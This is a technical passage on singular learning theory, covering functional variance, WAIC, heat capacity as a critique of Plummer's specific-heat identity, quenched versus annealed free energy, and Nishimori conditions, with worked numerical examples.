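$$V_n(\beta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\log p(X_i|w)\big),\qquad \nu(\beta)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac\beta2\,\mathbb E[V_n(\beta)].$$

This definition of $\nu$ follows *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku, 2025). In a regular model with $d$ parameters that contains the true distribution, $V_n(\beta)$ tends to $d/\beta$ on average, so $\nu=d/2$ at every temperature.

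For the ten coin tosses with seven heads, the posterior variance of the log-likelihood is 0.046 for each head and 0.197 for each tail. The variance is larger for tails because $\log(1-w)$ is steeper than $\log w$ where the posterior is concentrated. The functional variance is $7\times0.046+3\times0.197=0.91$, near the limiting value of 1 for one regular parameter.

### Four losses from two constants

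Watanabe compares two ways of predicting from the tempered posterior. The Bayes forecast averages the predicted probabilities over the posterior, and its loss is the log loss of that average. The Gibbs forecast uses a single parameter drawn from the posterior, and its loss is the average log loss over such draws. For the training and test losses of each forecast, the table gives the limit of $n$ times the expected excess over the loss of the true distribution.

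| Forecast | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | $\dfrac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}-\nu$ | $\dfrac{\lambda-\nu}{\beta}+\nu$ |
| Gibbs | $\dfrac\lambda\beta-\nu$ | $\dfrac\lambda\beta+\nu$ |

The midpoint of the two Gibbs losses comes from the volume law. After multiplication by $n$, a parameter with noise-free energy $t$ has a test excess of $t$ and a training excess of $t-\sqrt t\,\xi$. Their average is $t-\tfrac12\sqrt t\,\xi$, and the integration by parts over $t$ in Watanabe's proof of the $\lambda/n$ law shows that the posterior mean of this average is $\lambda/\beta$.

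The gap between them arises because the posterior depends on each training point. If we change the exponent on one point's likelihood and hold the others fixed, the posterior mean of that point's log-likelihood changes at a rate equal to the log-likelihood's posterior variance. Lowering the exponent from $\beta$ to zero removes the point from the posterior and raises its average loss by about $\beta$ times that variance. Summing these increases over the points gives about $\beta V_n$, whose expected value tends to $2\nu$.

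When a log-likelihood varies little over the posterior, the logarithm of the average likelihood exceeds the average log-likelihood by about half the variance. The Bayes losses are therefore lower than the Gibbs losses by $V_n/2$, or $\nu/\beta$ on average. For the ten tosses, the actual difference in total training loss is 0.41, and half the functional variance is 0.46.

In a singular model, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ generally differ. For example, the model $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$, with the truth at $t=0$ and a uniform prior on $t$ around zero, has $\lambda=\tfrac16$. With $u=\sqrt n\,t^3$, the energy is $u^2/2-\xi u$ and the prior density of $u$ is proportional to $|u|^{-2/3}$. For large $n$, the functional variance is the posterior variance of $u$, and numerical integration over $u$ and the noise $\xi$ gives $\nu(1)=0.278$.

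| Excess loss times $n$, at $\beta=1$ | Normal mean | $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes training | $-0.50$ | $-0.39$ |
| Bayes test | $0.50$ | $0.17$ |
| Gibbs training | $0.00$ | $-0.11$ |
| Gibbs test | $1.00$ | $0.44$ |

The singular model has a lower test loss than the regular model but a higher Bayes training loss. A low training loss is therefore an unreliable sign of a low test loss, and the correction needed to estimate test loss from training loss depends on $\nu$.

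### Equations of state and WAIC

The training losses can supply this correction. The gap between test and training is $2\nu/n$ for both forecasts, and the two training losses differ by $\nu/(\beta n)$. Eliminating $\nu$ gives

$$\mathbb E[\text{Bayes test}-\text{Bayes training}]=2\beta\,\mathbb E[\text{Gibbs training}-\text{Bayes training}]+o(1/n).$$

The same equation holds with the Gibbs gap on the left-hand side. Watanabe calls the two equations "equations of state" because they hold for any true distribution, model, prior and singularity that meet his assumptions.

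The name "equation of state" has little to do with its use in physics, where such an equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a substance in equilibrium and usually contains constants that differ between substances. Watanabe's equations have no counterpart to pressure or volume, and he notes that they give no direct information about the singularities. They more closely resemble fluctuation–response relations in physics, since they connect the posterior's spread to its response to each data point. He also calls the equality of the Bayes–Gibbs difference on training and test data a conservation law, although it does not describe a quantity that stays constant over time.

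The practical result is the widely applicable information criterion, or WAIC, an estimate of the Bayes test loss that needs only posterior samples and the training data:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}=\text{Bayes training loss}+\frac{\beta}{n}V_n(\beta).$$

Watanabe's first version of WAIC used $2\beta$ times the difference between the two training losses instead of $\beta V_n/n$. For the coin at $\beta=1$, the Bayes training loss is 0.613 per toss. The functional variance term adds 0.091, so WAIC is 0.705, compared with the leave-one-out loss of 0.706. The first version gives 0.696. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\beta V_n$ tends to $d$, the penalty in Akaike's information criterion.

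WAIC can be computed without knowing $\lambda$. In the reduced-rank regression experiment described earlier, Watanabe also subtracted the loss of the true distribution from the first version of WAIC and averaged the result over the 25 datasets.

| Hidden units | Excess test loss | WAIC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0284 | 0.0251 |
| 4 | 0.0308 | 0.0272 |
| 5 | 0.0330 | 0.0302 |
| 6 | 0.0350 | 0.0314 |

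The estimates are about a tenth too low, which is within the sampling error of 25 datasets. The spread between datasets was much larger, at 0.007 to 0.010 for a single WAIC value.

A sample that makes the excess test loss higher than average also makes WAIC's estimate of it lower than average. Watanabe (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation agree asymptotically on each dataset, not just on average. At $\beta=1$, the excess loss that either one estimates and the actual excess test loss add up to about $2\lambda/n$, which does not depend on the sample drawn.

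When estimating a normal mean, suppose the sample mean is two standard errors from the true mean. The excess test loss is $2/n$, but WAIC estimates it as $-1/n$. If the sample mean equals the true mean, the excess test loss is nearly zero, and WAIC estimates it as $1/n$. The excess test loss and its WAIC estimate both average $1/(2n)$ over datasets.

### Plummer's specific heat

The definition of $\nu$ as a rescaled variance resembles the physicists' formula for heat capacity. Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, argues that $\nu$ is exactly a specific heat, the second derivative of the free energy with respect to temperature. His lemma says

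$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\beta^2}\big(\beta F(\beta)\big)=\frac12V_n(\beta),\qquad \beta F(\beta)=-\log Z(\beta).$$

The second derivative of $\log Z(\beta)$ is the variance of the total energy, so the second derivative of $-\log Z(\beta)$ is minus the variance. The main proposition in Plummer's March 2026 revision still has the wrong sign, a plus, although the background section correctly has a minus. His December definition also raises the prior to the power $\beta$, which should add a log-prior term to the energy, but his derivative leaves that term out.

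The sign is easy to correct, but the proof also treats the variance of a sum as the sum of the variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\beta\Big(\sum_i\log p(X_i|w)\Big)=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_\beta\big(\log p(X_i|w)\big).$$

This would be true if the log-likelihoods of different data points were uncorrelated under the posterior. They are correlated because they all depend on the same $w$. The data points are independent draws from $q$, but this does not remove the correlation, because the posterior variance holds the data fixed and varies $w$.

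If each data point has its own exponent $\beta_i$, the second derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ is the posterior covariance of the two points' log-likelihoods. These covariances form an $n\times n$ matrix. The functional variance is the sum of its diagonal entries, whereas the variance of the total energy is the sum of all $n^2$ entries, because changing the temperature changes all the exponents together.

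For the coin, the diagonal entries add up to 0.91 and the whole matrix adds up to 0.39, so the covariances between different tosses contribute $-0.53$. Raising $w$ improves the fit to every head and worsens the fit to every tail, and near the best fit these effects almost cancel in the total.

The same cancellation occurs for the normal mean. With a large sample, the posterior variance of $w$ is about $1/(\beta n)$. Writing $\delta$ for the distance of $w$ from the posterior mean, which is close to $\bar x$,

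$$\log p(X_i|w)\approx\text{constant}+(X_i-\bar x)\,\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2 .$$

The term linear in $\delta$ dominates the variance of each point's log-likelihood, and summing these variances gives $1/\beta$. In the total log-likelihood this term vanishes because the deviations $X_i-\bar x$ add up to zero, leaving $-n\delta^2/2$, which has variance $1/(2\beta^2)$. With $n=99$, $\beta=1$, a standard normal prior and a true mean of zero, the functional variance averages 0.985 over datasets and the variance of the total log-likelihood averages 0.490.

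Plummer explains the factor of ½ in his lemma as a normalisation. But no constant factor can make the identity hold for all $\beta$, because in this example the functional variance, $1/\beta$, is $2\beta$ times the variance of the total, $1/(2\beta^2)$. The two have to be multiplied by different powers of $\beta$ to agree. Multiplying the functional variance by $\beta/2$ gives ½, as does multiplying the variance of the total by $\beta^2$. Plummer multiplies the functional variance by $\beta/2$ in some places and by $\beta^2/2$ in others. With $\beta^2/2$, the result for a normal mean would be $\beta/2$ instead of a constant.

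The paper also claims that $-\nu$ is the constant term in the expansion of the free energy. In the Gaussian example, $\nu$ is $\tfrac12$ whether the true mean is 0 or 3, but the expected constant is $-\tfrac12$ in the first case and 4 in the second.

In his later paper on response functions, Plummer gives the correct sign for the second derivative of $\log Z$. He also lists the variance of the total log-likelihood and the sum of pointwise variances as separate quantities, but he still interprets $\nu$ as the curvature of the free energy.

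### What the heat capacity is

Watanabe's expansion gives the correct formula. The average energy at inverse temperature $\beta$ is the total Gibbs training loss. Subtract the total loss of the optimal distribution, average over datasets, and let $n$ grow. By the table of four losses,

$$\mathbb E\,\mathbb E_\beta[nL_n(w)-nL_n(w_0)]\;\to\;\frac\lambda\beta-\nu(\beta).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\beta$ and multiplying by $-\beta^2$ gives the data-averaged heat capacity,

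$$\mathbb E[C(\beta)]\;\to\;\lambda+\beta^2\nu'(\beta).$$

The derivation here assumes that the limit in $n$ and the derivative in $\beta$ can be exchanged, which holds if the average third cumulant of the energy stays bounded near the chosen $\beta$ as $n$ grows. The formula is already in the literature for $\beta=1$. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, credits Watanabe with the limit $\lambda+\nu'(1)$ for the variance of the total log-likelihood. Gelman and colleagues proposed twice this variance as an effective number of parameters in 2004, well before Plummer compared it with specific heat.

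In a regular model that contains the truth, $\nu$ is $d/2$ at every temperature, so its derivative is zero and the heat capacity is $\lambda=d/2$. The heat capacity therefore happens to equal $\nu$ in this case, but the two differ in the singular model $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$. Numerical integration gives the following limits for large $n$, with $\lambda=0.167$ throughout.

| $\beta$ | $\nu(\beta)$ | Heat capacity |
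|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.257 |
| 4 | 0.408 | 0.474 |

At high temperature, $\nu$ and the heat capacity are both close to $\lambda$, because the noise in the energy matters less and the heat capacity approaches its noise-free value. At low temperature, the posterior concentrates around the nonzero value of $u$ that best fits the noise. The energy is quadratic there, so both tend to the regular value of ½. The heat capacity is below $\nu$ at $\beta=1$ and above it at $\beta=4$, so neither bounds the other.

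The singular fluctuation $\nu$ and the heat capacity can differ even in a regular model if the model is wrong. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) covers regular models that do not contain the true distribution. In its formulas for the expected losses, $d/2$ replaces $\lambda$, but $\nu$ is a separate constant. Suppose we fit a normal mean assuming a variance of 1, when the true variance is 4. The deviations $X_i-\bar x$ are typically twice as large as they would be under the model, so the functional variance is $4/\beta$ and $\nu=2$. The variance of the total energy is still $1/(2\beta^2)$, and the heat capacity is still ½. The gap between training and test loss is larger, which is reflected in $\nu$ but not in the heat capacity.

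### What Plummer's experiments measured

Plummer's revised paper reports experiments on a mixture of two normals and on reduced-rank regression, each with 200 data points. The regression has eight predictors and six responses, and its true and fitted ranks are both 2. The prior on the factors is standard normal, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and tempering affects only the likelihood. For each model, Plummer ran four Markov chains at each $\beta$ value (0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5 and 2) and kept 1,000 samples per chain.

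In both models, his estimate of $\nu$ fell smoothly as $\beta$ rose. In the mixture, the posterior variance of the components' shares closely tracked this estimate. In the regression, the variances of the fitted matrix's overall size and effective rank did too. Across independent datasets, the gap between test and training loss matched $2\nu/n$ to within Monte Carlo error.

These experiments estimate the sum of pointwise variances. They do not compare it with the variance of the total energy or with a measured second derivative of the free energy, so they cannot test the specific-heat identity. The agreement between the loss gap and $2\nu/n$ supports Watanabe's equation of state, which uses the pointwise sum.

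The regression would also be a poor test of the identity. When the fitted rank equals the true rank, the only redundancy is that the factors can be mixed without changing their product. The model then behaves like a regular one with 25 parameters, 24 for the rank-2 matrix and one for the noise level. Both $\nu$ and the heat capacity should be near 12.5, so they would agree in a direct comparison whether or not the identity holds for singular models. A fitted rank of 3, which exceeds the true rank, would be more informative.

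The similar curves are weak evidence too. Once the posterior is concentrated around a regular solution, the variance of almost any smooth function of the fitted distribution falls roughly as $1/\beta$, and so does the functional variance. Both would therefore decline even if neither explained the other. In a regular model, $\nu$, which is the functional variance multiplied by $\beta/2$, should stay level, so the decline in the regression may mean that the plotted estimate lacks the factor of $\beta$.

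### Estimating λ from energy fluctuations

The corrected formula suggests a way to measure the learning coefficient $\lambda$. The unwanted term $\beta^2\nu'(\beta)$ should disappear as $\beta$ goes to zero, leaving $\lambda$, but $\beta n$ must still be large for the volume law to apply.

Imai uses $\beta=1/\log n$, which meets both requirements. His estimator is the heat capacity at that temperature,

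$$\hat\lambda=\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

He obtains it by differentiating Watanabe's expansion of the average energy at high temperature. The estimator tends to $\lambda$ with an error of order $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Halving the error of an estimate from 1,000 observations would take about $10^{12}$ observations.

Imai tested it on the mixture of two normals with data from $\mathcal N(0,1)$, where $\lambda=\tfrac34$. For each sample size he simulated 1,000 datasets and computed the heat capacity at $\beta=1/\log n$ and at $\beta=1$. The table gives the means, with standard deviations in brackets.

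| $n$ | $\beta=1/\log n$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.835 (0.138) | 0.866 (0.205) |
| 200 | 0.807 (0.143) | 0.837 (0.286) |
| 1,000 | 0.764 (0.139) | 0.786 (0.272) |

The estimates at $\beta=1$ are further from ¾ and more variable. At 1,000 observations their mean is 0.036 too high, about four standard errors. Imai suggests that $\nu'(1)$ may cause the extra bias. The high-temperature mean is also too high, by about three standard errors, so some of the excess comes from the finite sample. The figures are consistent with a small positive $\nu'(1)$ in this model but don't establish it.

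Watanabe had earlier proposed estimating $\lambda$ from the change in average energy between two temperatures. When the temperatures were close together, the standard deviation of that estimate at 1,000 observations was 0.887, over six times that of Imai's estimator. Dividing the small difference between two noisy averages by a small change in temperature magnifies the noise. As with the oscillator, measuring fluctuations at one temperature avoids this problem.

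Averaging over 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations also reduced the standard deviation, to 0.013. Simulating requires choosing a true distribution, and $\lambda$ depends on that choice. Imai does so for each candidate model in turn, and uses the resulting estimates in Drton and Plummer's information criterion for singular models when no exact formula for $\lambda$ is available. For reduced-rank regression, where exact values are available, all 15 of his estimates were within 0.35 of the true learning coefficients, which ranged from 5.5 to 17.5.

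Imai's expansion also omits the logarithmic correction that arises when the multiplicity exceeds one. That correction depends on $\beta n$, which is only about 145 when $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\log n$. His estimator should therefore be less accurate for models like the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$ than the mixture results suggest.

Hayashi and colleagues combine Imai's estimator with the average energy and functional variance at $\beta=1/\log n$ to obtain the expected WAIC at $\beta=1$, without sampling the ordinary posterior. Their exact asymptotic relation is

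$$n\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{WAIC}]=\mathbb E\,\mathbb E_{1/\log n}[nL_n]-\lambda(\log n-1)+\nu\!\left(\frac1{\log n}\right)+o(1).$$

Substituting an estimate for $\lambda$ multiplies the estimate's error by $\log n-1$, which is 5.9 at 1,000 observations. For a single dataset from Imai's mixture, the typical error of 0.139 becomes about 0.8. This is larger than the excess test loss that WAIC is supposed to detect, which is 0.75 on the same scale (multiplied by $n$).

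## Averaging over datasets: quenched and annealed free energy

The expected WAIC is an average over datasets, like many quantities in the preceding sections. We can average the free energy over datasets in two ways, and the learning coefficient can drop out of one of them.

A Bayesian learner faces two kinds of randomness. The parameters vary under the posterior, while the data are drawn at random once and then stay fixed. The same situation arises in an alloy whose impurities sit at fixed random positions while the magnetic moments around them fluctuate. Physicists call the impurities quenched disorder because quenching a hot metal locks its atoms in place. LaMont and Wiggins use the same term for the data.

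Divide each likelihood by the true density to get the normalised partition function,

$$\tilde Z_n(\beta)=\int\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n\left(\frac{p(X_i|w)}{q(X_i)}\right)^{\beta}dw .$$

The quenched free energy is $\mathbb E[-\log\tilde Z_n(\beta)]$, where $\mathbb E$ averages over datasets. The annealed free energy is $-\log\mathbb E[\tilde Z_n(\beta)]$. The annealed average treats the data as if they could adjust to the parameters, just as atoms can move while a metal is annealed, or cooled slowly. A learner has one fixed dataset, so the quenched average is the relevant one, but the annealed average is much easier to calculate.

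By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The annealed free energy is therefore never greater than the quenched one.

### Why the annealed average loses λ at β = 1

At $\beta=1$ we can average over the data before integrating over the parameters. Each data point contributes

$$\int q(x)\,\frac{p(x|w)}{q(x)}\,dx=\int p(x|w)\,dx=1,$$

whatever $w$ is. The average normalised evidence is therefore exactly 1, and the annealed free energy is zero for every $n$, every prior and every $\lambda$.

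Ten tosses of a fair coin, with a uniform prior on the bias, show how this happens. A particular sequence with $h$ heads has normalised evidence $2^{10}\,h!\,(10-h)!/11!$, and there are $\binom{10}{h}$ such sequences, each with probability $2^{-10}$. Each value of $h$ therefore contributes $1/11$ to the average evidence. Ten heads occur in one of 1,024 datasets on average but contribute as much as five heads, which occur in about a quarter of them. The quenched free energy is 0.52.

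The calculation has two conditions. The true density must be positive wherever the model's density is, or some of the integral is missing. We must also divide by the true density before averaging. (Realizability matters only if we divide by the best density in the model instead, because the two are then the same.)

The division only shifts the quenched free energy by a known constant, but its effect on the annealed free energy is more than a constant shift. For the Gaussian mean with the truth at zero, the average of the raw likelihood $\prod_ip(X_i|w)$ is proportional to $e^{-nw^2/4}$, so $\lambda$ reappears in the annealed free energy. But after we subtract the true distribution's expected loss, this version of the annealed free energy is $-13.2$ at $n=99$, compared with a quenched value of 1.81, and the error grows in proportion to $n$.

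### Rényi divergence below β = 1

For $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the average of each factor depends on $w$:

$$\mathbb E[\tilde Z_n(\beta)]=\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-n(1-\beta)D_\beta(w)}dw,\qquad D_\beta(w)=\frac{1}{\beta-1}\log\int p(x|w)^\beta q(x)^{1-\beta}dx .$$

$D_\beta$ is the Rényi divergence of order $\beta$ from the model to the truth. It is zero where the two distributions agree. Near the optimal set, $(1-\beta)D_\beta$ is close to $\beta(1-\beta)K$.

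Haussler and Opper (1996), in *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, prove a bound that extends the comparison beyond that neighbourhood. If the ratios between the densities have fixed upper and lower bounds, the exponent $(1-\beta)D_\beta$ lies between two positive multiples of $K$. The integral then shrinks at the same rate as the noise-free integral of $e^{-nK}$, so the annealed free energy is again $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term.

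The bounded term contains $\lambda\log(1-\beta)$, which falls to minus infinity as $\beta$ approaches 1. Close to $\beta=1$, the $\lambda\log n$ growth is therefore visible only when the sample size $n$ is much larger than $1/(1-\beta)$. Above $\beta=1$, the average partition function can be infinite. For the Gaussian mean with a standard normal prior and $\beta=1.1$, it is infinite from ten data points onwards.

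### Bounds on the quenched value

The noise-free integral gives an upper bound on the quenched free energy. Let $K_n(w)$ be the average of $\log(q(X_i)/p(X_i|w))$ over the data, so that its expected value is $K(w)$. By the energy–entropy identity, any distribution $r$ over parameters satisfies

$$-\log\tilde Z_n(\beta)\le\mathbb E_r[\beta nK_n(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(r,\varphi).$$

Choose $r$ proportional to $\varphi e^{-\beta nK}$, which does not depend on the data, and average both sides over datasets. The right-hand side becomes the noise-free free energy, so

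$$-\log\mathbb E[\tilde Z_n(\beta)]\;\le\;\mathbb E[-\log\tilde Z_n(\beta)]\;\le\;-\log\int\varphi(w)e^{-\beta nK(w)}dw .$$

The table gives all three values for some earlier examples. In the Gaussian example the true mean is zero. In the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, the true slope is zero, the inputs are $\pm1$, and the prior on $a$ and $b$ is uniform on $[-1,1]^2$.

| Example | $n$ | $\beta$ | Annealed | Quenched | Noise-free |
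|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian mean | 99 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| Gaussian mean | 99 | 1/2 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| $y=abx+$ noise | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.82 |
| $y=abx+$ noise | 1,000 | 1/2 | 1.31 | 1.37 | 1.56 |

The upper bound proves half of Watanabe's formula for the average free energy without any analysis of the noise. It shows that the expected normalised free energy is at most $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. The matching lower bound is harder to prove at $\beta=1$, where the annealed free energy gives a lower bound of only zero.

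According to Haussler and Opper, the noise-free value for a regular model with $d$ parameters at $\beta=1$ exceeds the exact one by about $d/2$ in large samples. In the Gaussian example, the gap is already 0.495 at $n=99$.

### Rare datasets dominate the average

In the Gaussian example, $\xi=\sqrt n\,\bar x$ is the distance of the sample mean from the truth in standard errors. In terms of $\xi$, the normalised evidence found earlier is

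$$\tilde Z_n(1)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\!\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{\xi^2}{2}\right).$$

The probability density of $\xi$ falls as $e^{-\xi^2/2}$, only slightly faster than the evidence grows. Their product is a normal density with variance $n+1$, so at $n=99$ its standard deviation is ten standard errors.

| Distance of the sample mean from the truth | Share of datasets | Share of the average evidence |
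|---|---|---|
| Under 3 standard errors | 99.7% | 24% |
| 3 to 5 standard errors | 0.27% | 15% |
| Over 5 standard errors | 0.00006% | 62% |

The normalised evidence has a mean of 1 across datasets but a median of 0.125. Someone who estimated the mean from a thousand simulated datasets would usually get about 0.25 and might conclude that the formula was wrong.

The same effect occurs in communication theory. Merhav's *A Statistical-Physics Refinement of Soft Covering* studies a partition function that depends on a randomly chosen codebook. In part of the phase diagram, atypical codebooks dominate the average over codebooks, which exceeds the value for a typical codebook by a factor that grows exponentially with the message length.

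A power of the partition function between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of rare datasets. *Free energies of Boltzmann Machines* (2018) uses $\tfrac1k\log\mathbb E[Z^k]$, up to a scale factor, to interpolate between the annealed average at $k=1$ and the quenched one as $k\to0$. For the Gaussian mean at $\beta=1$, with the sign changed to give a free energy, this is

$$-\frac1k\log\mathbb E[\tilde Z_n^k]=\tfrac12\log(n+1)+\frac1{2k}\log\!\left(1-\frac{kn}{n+1}\right).$$

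At $n=99$ it equals 0 for $k=1$, 1.07 for $k=0.9$, 1.62 for $k=0.5$ and 1.78 for $k=0.1$, and it tends to 1.81 as $k \to 0$. For any fixed $k$ below 1, the coefficient of $\log n$ is ½, the correct value of $\lambda$. The two logarithms cancel only at $k=1$.

The replica method usually starts from whole-number moments. In this example, every such moment from the second upwards is infinite, even with one data point, so the method can't start there.

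### Free energy of a single dataset

The quenched average need not be close to the free energy of the dataset at hand. For the Gaussian mean, the normalised free energy is $\tfrac12\log(n+1)$ minus almost exactly $\xi^2/2$, and the distribution of $\xi$ is the same at every sample size. The standard deviation of the normalised free energy is 0.70 at $n=99$ and tends to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ as $n$ grows. For the singular model $\mathcal N(t^3,1)$ with the truth at $t=0$, numerical integration gives a limiting standard deviation of 0.40.

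Physicists call a quantity self-averaging if its value for one large sample is almost certainly close to its average over the disorder. They usually apply the term to the free energy per particle. In *Rigorous Results on the Hopfield Model of Neural Networks*, Bovier and Gayrard prove self-averaging for a network that stores random patterns. As the network grows, its free energy converges almost surely to a nonrandom limit if the ratio of patterns to neurons tends to zero.

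We can make the Gaussian example self-average by adding parameters. With 10,000 independent means and 99 observations of each, the normalised free energy is a sum of 10,000 independent copies of the one-parameter free energy. Its mean is about 18,000 and its standard deviation is 70, or 0.4% of the mean. With one parameter, the standard deviation is 39% of the mean at $n=99$ and still 11% at $n=10^6$.

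Watanabe's limit lowers the temperature without adding particles, so the fluctuations become small relative to $\lambda\log n$ only as $1/\log n$.

The unnormalised free energy $F_n$ includes the loss of the true distribution on the sample, which is the same for every model and cancels in any comparison. This loss makes $F_n/n$ converge to the entropy of the true distribution, so the convergence does not make $F_n$ better behaved for comparing models. At $n=99$, the loss also gives $F_n$ a standard deviation of about 7, ten times that of the part that depends on the model.

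The lack of self-averaging makes it harder to estimate $\lambda$ from the growth of the free energy. For a regular model with three parameters, the expected normalised free energy rises by about 1.04 between 50 and 100 observations. The standard deviation for one dataset is about 1.2, so we need many datasets at each size to measure the slope.

### When the annealed and high-temperature calculations work

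Seung and colleagues used the annealed approximation in their 1992 theory because it replaces a replica calculation with an average over one example. If a classifier has error rate $\varepsilon$ and its energy is the number of training mistakes, then

$$\mathbb E[e^{-\beta\cdot\text{mistakes}}]=\big(1-\varepsilon(1-e^{-\beta})\big)^n .$$

This average depends on the weights, unlike the average normalised evidence at $\beta=1$. With noiseless labels, the true distribution gives zero probability to every wrong label, so the condition that made that average exactly 1 fails even for a probabilistic version of the classifier.

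For rules that the network can represent, Seung and colleagues found that the approximation predicts the generalisation error of perceptrons very well. They then assumed it also holds for multilayer networks and used it to classify the possible shapes of learning curves for such rules.

The annealed approximation fails for rules that the network cannot represent because even the best network then makes some mistakes, and their number varies between datasets. The annealed average gives extra weight to datasets with few mistakes. If the best network errs on 10% of examples and $\beta=1$, the average mainly reflects datasets on which it errs on only about 4%. Seung and colleagues also found that these rules can produce spin-glass phases, which an annealed calculation misses. In these phases, high barriers separate many minima of nearly equal energy.

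The high-temperature limit avoids most of these problems. As $\beta$ goes to zero with $\beta n$ fixed, the noise term in the Gaussian example's tempered energy shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\beta$, while the noise-free part stays the same. In the next table, $\beta n=99$ throughout.

| $\beta$ | $n$ | Annealed | Quenched | Noise-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 1.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.30 |
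| 0.1 | 990 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, works out this limit for a perceptron with $N$ weights that learns from another perceptron. Let $\alpha=\beta n/N$ and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two weight vectors. If the weights are continuous, the free energy per weight is

$$\frac{\alpha\theta}{\pi}-\log\sin\theta$$

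up to a constant. The first term is the energy and the second is minus the entropy. The minimum is at $\tan\theta=\pi/\alpha$, so the error rate is $\tfrac1\pi\arctan(\pi/\alpha)$. It starts at one half, reaches 26% at $\alpha=3$ and 18% at $\alpha=5$, and eventually falls as $1/\alpha$.

At $\beta=0.01$, reaching $\alpha=5$ takes 500 examples per weight. The limit is useful mainly as a simplified model of learning. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1991) tested its approximate results with Monte Carlo simulations of perceptrons with discrete weights. The results were quantitatively accurate at high temperature but only qualitatively right at low temperature. For a yes-or-no output, the student jumps to perfect generalisation at every temperature. For a linear output, the jump occurs only at low temperature and leads to good but imperfect generalisation.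 The error then falls exponentially.

The limit also removes overfitting. *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019) uses it to compare activation functions and notes that training and test error become effectively identical. In Watanabe's formulas for the Gibbs forecast, the excess loss common to both errors, $\lambda/(\beta n)$, becomes much larger than the gap between them, $2\nu/n$, as $\beta$ goes to zero. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep learning, combines the annealed and high-temperature approximations to replace the training error with its average over datasets. This is a strong assumption for networks that fit their training data much better than new data.

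### When the truth comes from the prior

So far the true distribution has been fixed. Suppose instead that nature draws the true parameter $w^*$ from the learner's prior, generates the data from $p(x|w^*)$, and the learner uses $\beta=1$. Given the data, $w^*$ then has exactly the posterior distribution. No statistical test can distinguish it from another posterior draw, so for any function $f$ whose averages exist,

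$$\mathbb E[f(w,w^*)]=\mathbb E[f(w,w')],$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the posterior. Physicists call this setting the Nishimori conditions, after Hidetoshi Nishimori, who found exact results for disordered magnets at a special temperature in 1980. The special temperature is the one that matches the randomness of the magnet's couplings. In Bayesian learning the matching value is $\beta=1$.

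Averages of a single draw agree too. The expected total loss of a posterior draw equals that of the true parameter, so the average energy relative to the truth is exactly zero at every $n$. The expected normalised free energy is therefore entirely entropic:

$$\mathbb E[-\log\tilde Z_n(1)]=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior},\text{prior})=I(w^*;X_1,\dots,X_n).$$

The last quantity is the mutual information between the parameter and the data, which measures how much we expect to learn about the parameter from the data. For the Gaussian mean at $n=99$, it equals 2.30, the value found earlier for a true mean drawn from the prior. Datasets whose sample mean is ten standard errors from zero dominated the annealed average when the true mean was zero. They are common here because the true mean varies by about ten standard errors.

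Haussler and Opper also prove that the annealed free energy at any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, averaged over truths drawn from the prior, is at most the mutual information. Jensen's inequality alone does not give this bound, because the bound relates an annealed value at one temperature to a quenched value at another. In the Gaussian example, using $\beta=\tfrac12$ for the lower bound gives $2.10\le2.30\le2.80$. The individual truths for which the lower bound fails by more than $c$ have total prior probability at most $e^{-c}$.

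But averaging over the prior can hide a singularity. In the regression $y=abx+\text{noise}$, a continuous prior almost never gives a slope of exactly zero. For any other slope, the optimal parameters form smooth curves with $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $m=1$, so the mutual information has no $\log\log n$ term. In the ten-layer linear network described earlier, $\lambda$ is 2,750 when the true map is zero but 5,000 when it has full rank, as a map drawn from a continuous prior does with probability one.

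LaMont and Wiggins draw the true parameter from the prior, so their averages, taken literally, give the learning coefficient at a typical true parameter. Their result for singular models holds only if the true parameter is fixed at the singularity or the prior gives singular parameters positive probability.

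## Computing the free energy with methods from physics

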